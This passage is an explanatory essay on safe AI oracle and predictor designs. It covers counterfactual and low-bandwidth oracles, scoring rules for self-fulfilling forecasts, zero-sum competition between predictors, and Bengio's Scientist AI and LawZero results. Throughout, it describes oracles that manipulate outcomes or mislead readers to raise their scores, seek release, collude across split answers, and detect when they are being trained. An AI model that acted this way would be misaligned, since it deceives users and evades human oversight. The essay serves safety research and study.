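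Once people read the forecast of 70, the price rises to 82. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this gap in a small experiment, in which they trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people did see it, a company made 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A forecaster who wanted the published prediction to be correct would have said 10.5, because the company would then have made 10.5.

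A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is sometimes more useful than a forecast that accounts for people's response. City officials who ask how many people next spring's flood will kill want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so that they can build a barrier and prevent those deaths. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about future risks in general. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the system's planning model. Users would then receive every real answer, but the builders would need enough access to that model to set its assumptions.

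A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, and people can ask it several questions at once and add up the scores. But each question must have an answer that the automatic system can measure without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Asking for a new drug is harder because the automatic system would have to make and test whatever molecule the oracle named, so the hidden answer would affect the world.

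People also lose the erased answers, and they can't get them back by asking another oracle the same question. If the first oracle expected them to do that, it would predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer. Training is slow too, because the oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce a thousand training examples.

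The design depends on the oracle caring only about its reward for the current question. If it also valued paperclips, it would give the answer that leads to more of them, since in 99 cases out of 100 this would not reduce its reward. It must also be unable to fool the automatic scorer or to foresee which answers the device will erase. An oracle that could foresee the erasures would have a reason to answer carefully only when its answer affected its score.

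### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may have a strong motive to get released, but it has to choose its answer from a fixed list. People leave anything that might be dangerous off the list. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anybody to let the oracle out.

This does not solve the share price problem. If the list is 70, 80, 90 and 100, an oracle rewarded for accuracy still picks 100, because people read every answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. Suppose investors ask which company's shares will rise most next week. Without an announcement, the best would rise by 10 per cent and the second best by 4. If an announcement adds 3 points to whichever company the oracle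 names, the second best would still rise by only 7 per cent, so the oracle has to name the best one to be right. If an announcement adds 8 points, the second best would rise by 12 per cent when named. The oracle would then be right whichever of the two it named, because its answer would decide which of them rose more.

The low-bandwidth oracle can also handle questions that have no measurable answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who want to know which research project on a list deserves funding. These people fund the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project turns out. They don't have to define "better" in advance, and may rely entirely on their own opinion. This is more flexible than the counterfactual design, but the oracle would earn as much for picking a project that merely impresses the judges as for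 picking one that deserves to impress them.

The drawback is that people learn very little from each answer. An answer chosen from a list of 1,024 items gives them ten bits of information, which is enough to pick out a promising drug but far too little to describe a new one. People have to think of the candidates first and be right that none of them is dangerous.

The oracle must also care only about its next answer, or it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people trust no message longer than five bits, so they ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check the first half before they run the second oracle. But if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both can benefit from the release that follows.

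### Why the best score rarely goes to an honest forecast

People will often want to read and rely on a forecast that affects them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a better scoring rule could make this possible. They counted a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once it is public. By this standard, the honest forecast in the share example is 100, not 70. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point, because publishing it leaves it true.

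Rewarding accuracy favoured fixed points in the share example, but it usually doesn't when the oracle predicts probabilities. Proper scoring rules give higher average scores when the outcome is more certain, so an oracle that can push an event towards certainty gains by doing so. The penalty for a small misstatement grows with its square, while the gain from making the outcome more certain grows in direct proportion to it, so a small enough misstatement raises the oracle's average score.

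Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the oracle says 70 per cent, and each percentage point the oracle adds to its forecast raises the real chance by a fifth of a point. Under the quadratic rule from the land-tax example, the honest forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.79 on average. The highest-scoring forecast is about 77 per cent, which raises the real chance to about 71 per cent and scores slightly more, 0.793 on average.

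Stronger influence can do much more harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula for how readers react, the only honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both score 0.91 under the same quadratic rule, so even an AI limited to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. But the AI gets its highest score, 0.946, by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement misleads readers and raises the real chance of a run to 94.6 per cent, so it very probably destroys the bank.

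Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts can influence outcomes, no strictly proper scoring rule always gives an honest forecast the best score. Even if the world dampens a forecast's effect and only one honest forecast exists, a dishonest one may score better. If people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, an honest forecast has zero chance of getting the best score unless it expresses complete certainty.

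For events with only two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, they constructed scoring rules that keep the error of the best forecast as small as anyone likes. But these rules penalize mistakes at some probabilities far more than at others. If a change in the forecast can move the real probability by half as much, and the error must stay below 0.01, their formula makes accuracy near two-thirds about 360 times as important as accuracy near one-half. An AI trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. They showed that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no such rule exists, and some error remains that grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

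To see how large the errors might be, they simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly chosen reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast had an average error of 0.100, measured as a distance. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives about that figure. The simulations used simple linear reactions, so they are only a rough guide to real forecasts.

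In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Using a model that includes audits, Chan built a simple class of rules that avoids this problem for predictions with two possible outcomes.

Oesterheld and colleagues also suggested changing how the AI learns. Each round of training treats the result of the last forecast as fixed and teaches the AI to give the forecast that would have matched it. In the share example, an AI that starts with 70 sees a price of 82, so it says 82 next. The next prices are 89.2 and 93.5, and its forecasts gradually approach 100. The AI ends up with an honest forecast without ever choosing one for its effect.

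That is safer than rewarding the AI for the best score, but the result still depends on the AI's first guess. In the bank example, an AI that starts at 50 per cent will move towards 10 per cent, and one that starts at 70 per cent will move towards 90 per cent. Both AIs will give honest predictions, but the bank is likely to survive only in the first case.

### Making two predictors compete

A forecast affects the world because people act on it, so another approach is to list the actions they might take and ask the predictor what would follow from each. The predictor then no longer has to guess how people will react, but it can still lie about an option to stop them from choosing it.

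Hudson (2024) explains this in *Joint Scoring Rules* with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A user has two options. The first has a 50 per cent chance of a good result and the second 25 per cent. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest, the user takes the first option and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first option has only a 20 per cent chance, the user takes the second, which is worse but easier to predict, and its expected score is −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive to lie and still let the user always take the best option.

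Hudson's solution uses two or more predictors and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose there are two predictors, Ada and Bert. Ada claims 20 per cent for the first option, and Bert honestly says 50. The user believes the more favourable forecast for each option and so takes the first. Ada's expected score is −0.92 and Bert's is −0.69, so Ada's expected reward is −0.22 and Bert's is +0.22.

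If both had predicted 20 per cent, the user would have taken the second option and each predictor would have received zero. But either could then have gained 0.22 by giving an honest prediction for the first option. Steering the user towards an option that is easier to predict doesn't help either predictor, because it is easier for both.

Hudson proved that under this arrangement the user always gets the best option when neither predictor can gain by changing its forecasts. He also proved that, among rules that don't favor particular outcomes, actions or predictors, only such zero-sum scoring guarantees this, so the guarantee is unlikely to arise by accident. The user can handle a long list of options by repeatedly asking about two halves of the list and discarding one, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand options.

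Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. Their forecasts improved for the chosen actions but got worse overall across all actions. The user stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of forecast improved and the user continued to benefit. Zero-sum scoring also trained the steering out of networks that had already learned it.

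The proofs assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities, which real ones won't. The basic version also gives them no positive incentive to report honestly on options nobody takes, though Hudson extends the method to users who sometimes choose at random among acceptable options. The contest removes only what a predictor can gain within the contest, so two predictors that both had the goal of making more paperclips could still coordinate on a deliberately false prediction.

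### Scientist AI

An AI might learn to steer people even if its builders never reward it for that. Hudson mentions a model that trains only on historical data but, once people use it, infers that it can influence the outcome. He adds that dead people are much more predictable than living ones. A system that doesn't pursue a high score or any other goal would be safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed roughly this kind of system, called it Scientist AI, and acknowledged that it resembles the earlier oracles.

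It has two main parts. The world model produces theories that could explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. The inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system gives each theory a weight that depends on how short it is and how well it fits:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

Suppose one theory of a disease takes 10 bits to write down and another takes 13. The shorter one starts out 2³ = 8 times as likely. If the data are 16 times as probable under the longer theory, the longer theory ends up twice as likely as the shorter one. If a new drug has a 90 per cent chance of working under the shorter theory and a 30 per cent chance under the longer one, the inference machine weights each prediction by the probability of its theory and gets ⅓ × 90 + ⅔ × 30 = 50 per cent, instead of using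 only the more likely theory's 30 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors consider this important because a confident mistake can be disastrous when the stakes are high.

A chatbot's language model learns to continue a text as a person might, so it can pick up human motives along with human knowledge. Scientist AI would instead record that somebody wrote a sentence and look for possible causes, such as the sentence being true or the writer wanting to sell something. It could therefore learn a lot about liars without learning to deceive people itself.

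Bengio and colleagues say an agent needs three things to be dangerous: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control, and they restrict two for extra safety. Scientist AI can act only by giving probabilities, and it has no goals because it doesn't prefer one state of the world to another. For example, a program that estimates how likely White is to win a chess game, with equal penalties for errors in either direction, doesn't prefer either result, unlike a program that plays to win.

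Given the data and the system's rule for weighing theories, each question has one correct probability. A perfectly trained system would always give that probability, so it could not choose an answer for its effect. Real training only approximates this, but more computing power should bring it closer. If that is right, Scientist AI would become safer as it grew more powerful, the opposite of what the group fears from agents. The argument also requires that a system can carry out the difficult search for good theories without having goals about the world, which Yudkowsky had denied for oracles.

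As a further precaution, people could ask about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. In the share example, the AI would answer 70, like the counterfactual oracle, but nobody would have to hide any answers.

### Does acting on the answers bring the agent back?

A user could put Scientist AI in the kind of loop Wei Dai described for oracles, in which another program carries out each answer and then queries it for the next step towards a goal. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that the combined system would be an agent, whether the user made it on purpose or by accident. A user could also ask for a biological weapon or for propaganda and act on the answer directly.

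They reply that Scientist AI can supervise the loop. Before the other program takes a step, a second copy of Scientist AI estimates the probability that the step will cause serious harm. If this probability is above a limit set by people, the system withholds the answer or blocks the action. The supervisor has to be at least as capable as the agent it supervises, or the agent may find a way around it. The same method could supervise agents that other companies build.

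This is a reasonable answer for a careful user. People can read the goal, and a checker that doesn't pursue the goal reviews each step. This doesn't help against a user who removes the check. Bengio and colleagues concede that technical measures aren't enough and also call for laws and treaties. The check also needs a definition of harm and a limit on its probability. If the limit is one in a thousand, the system might block a risky operation that is a patient's only hope, and somebody has to decide whether it should.

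### What LawZero has proved and built

Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit developing Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical case for the safety of the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions, set out in full in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises it for general readers.

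The central requirement is "consequence invariance", which means that training must use only a fixed set of data and never favour one version of the predictor over another because of what happened when people used it. For example, the developers may not release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often, since this would favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true. They may include a record of what happened in the data for a later system. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training has never rewarded it for those effects.

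For self-fulfilling forecasts, the predictor works out what would happen if the system published each possible answer. In the bank example, it would find that forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true if published. A separate program then picks one using a written rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the safest. This fixes a weakness of the earlier training method, which let the first guess determine what happened to the bank. But somebody has to write the rule, and for most questions it is less obvious than in the bank example which accurate forecast is best for everyone.

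The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Here a predictor counts as "dangerous" if the probability that its use leads to serious harm is above a set limit, even though the system checks its answers and withholds those that look too risky. Because the same predictor estimates the risk, it can do such harm only by underestimating danger. In simplified notation, the theorem says:

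P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All the predictors that training might start from can be sorted into groups with similar errors on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training can make dangerous predictors at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

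These figures are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. The inequality is simple, so the case depends on the reasons to think R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that a difficult, harmful plan needs many wrong answers that fit together. If a plan succeeds only when the predictor underestimates the danger on 50 separate questions, and the chance of that is one in ten for each question, the chance for all 50 is 10⁻⁵⁰. For C, they argue that training doesn't favor such predictors, because the consequences of a predictor's answers play no part in training.

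The calculation for the 50 questions assumes that the mistakes are independent, but they may not be. A predictor with one false belief about viruses could underestimate the danger on all 50 questions. The theorem accounts for this, because such predictors would make R or C larger, but then the bound might not be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

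They also limit the theorem to hidden goals in a single predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, several predictors that affect one another, or agents that people build on top of a predictor. It compares the predictor with the best estimate anyone could make from its data, not with the truth, so even a perfectly honest predictor will call a water treatment safe if nothing in the data suggests that it causes cancer twenty years later. They also can't rule out that the network holds beliefs it can't put into words, though they think a hidden schemer would either show up in the network's explanations or make more errors in training.

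The paper specifies what separating facts from people's claims must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it. LawZero needs such a method because it wants to train the predictor from scratch on data processed this way, without starting from an existing language model. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors had planned a quicker first stage, in which developers would adapt an existing model to supervise other AIs.

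LawZero has also experimented on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have switched off parts of models' activity during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in operation, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use the difference to detect that it is being trained. A counterfactual oracle that found a similar clue to which of its answers would be erased could answer those questions carefully and give any answer at all to the rest.
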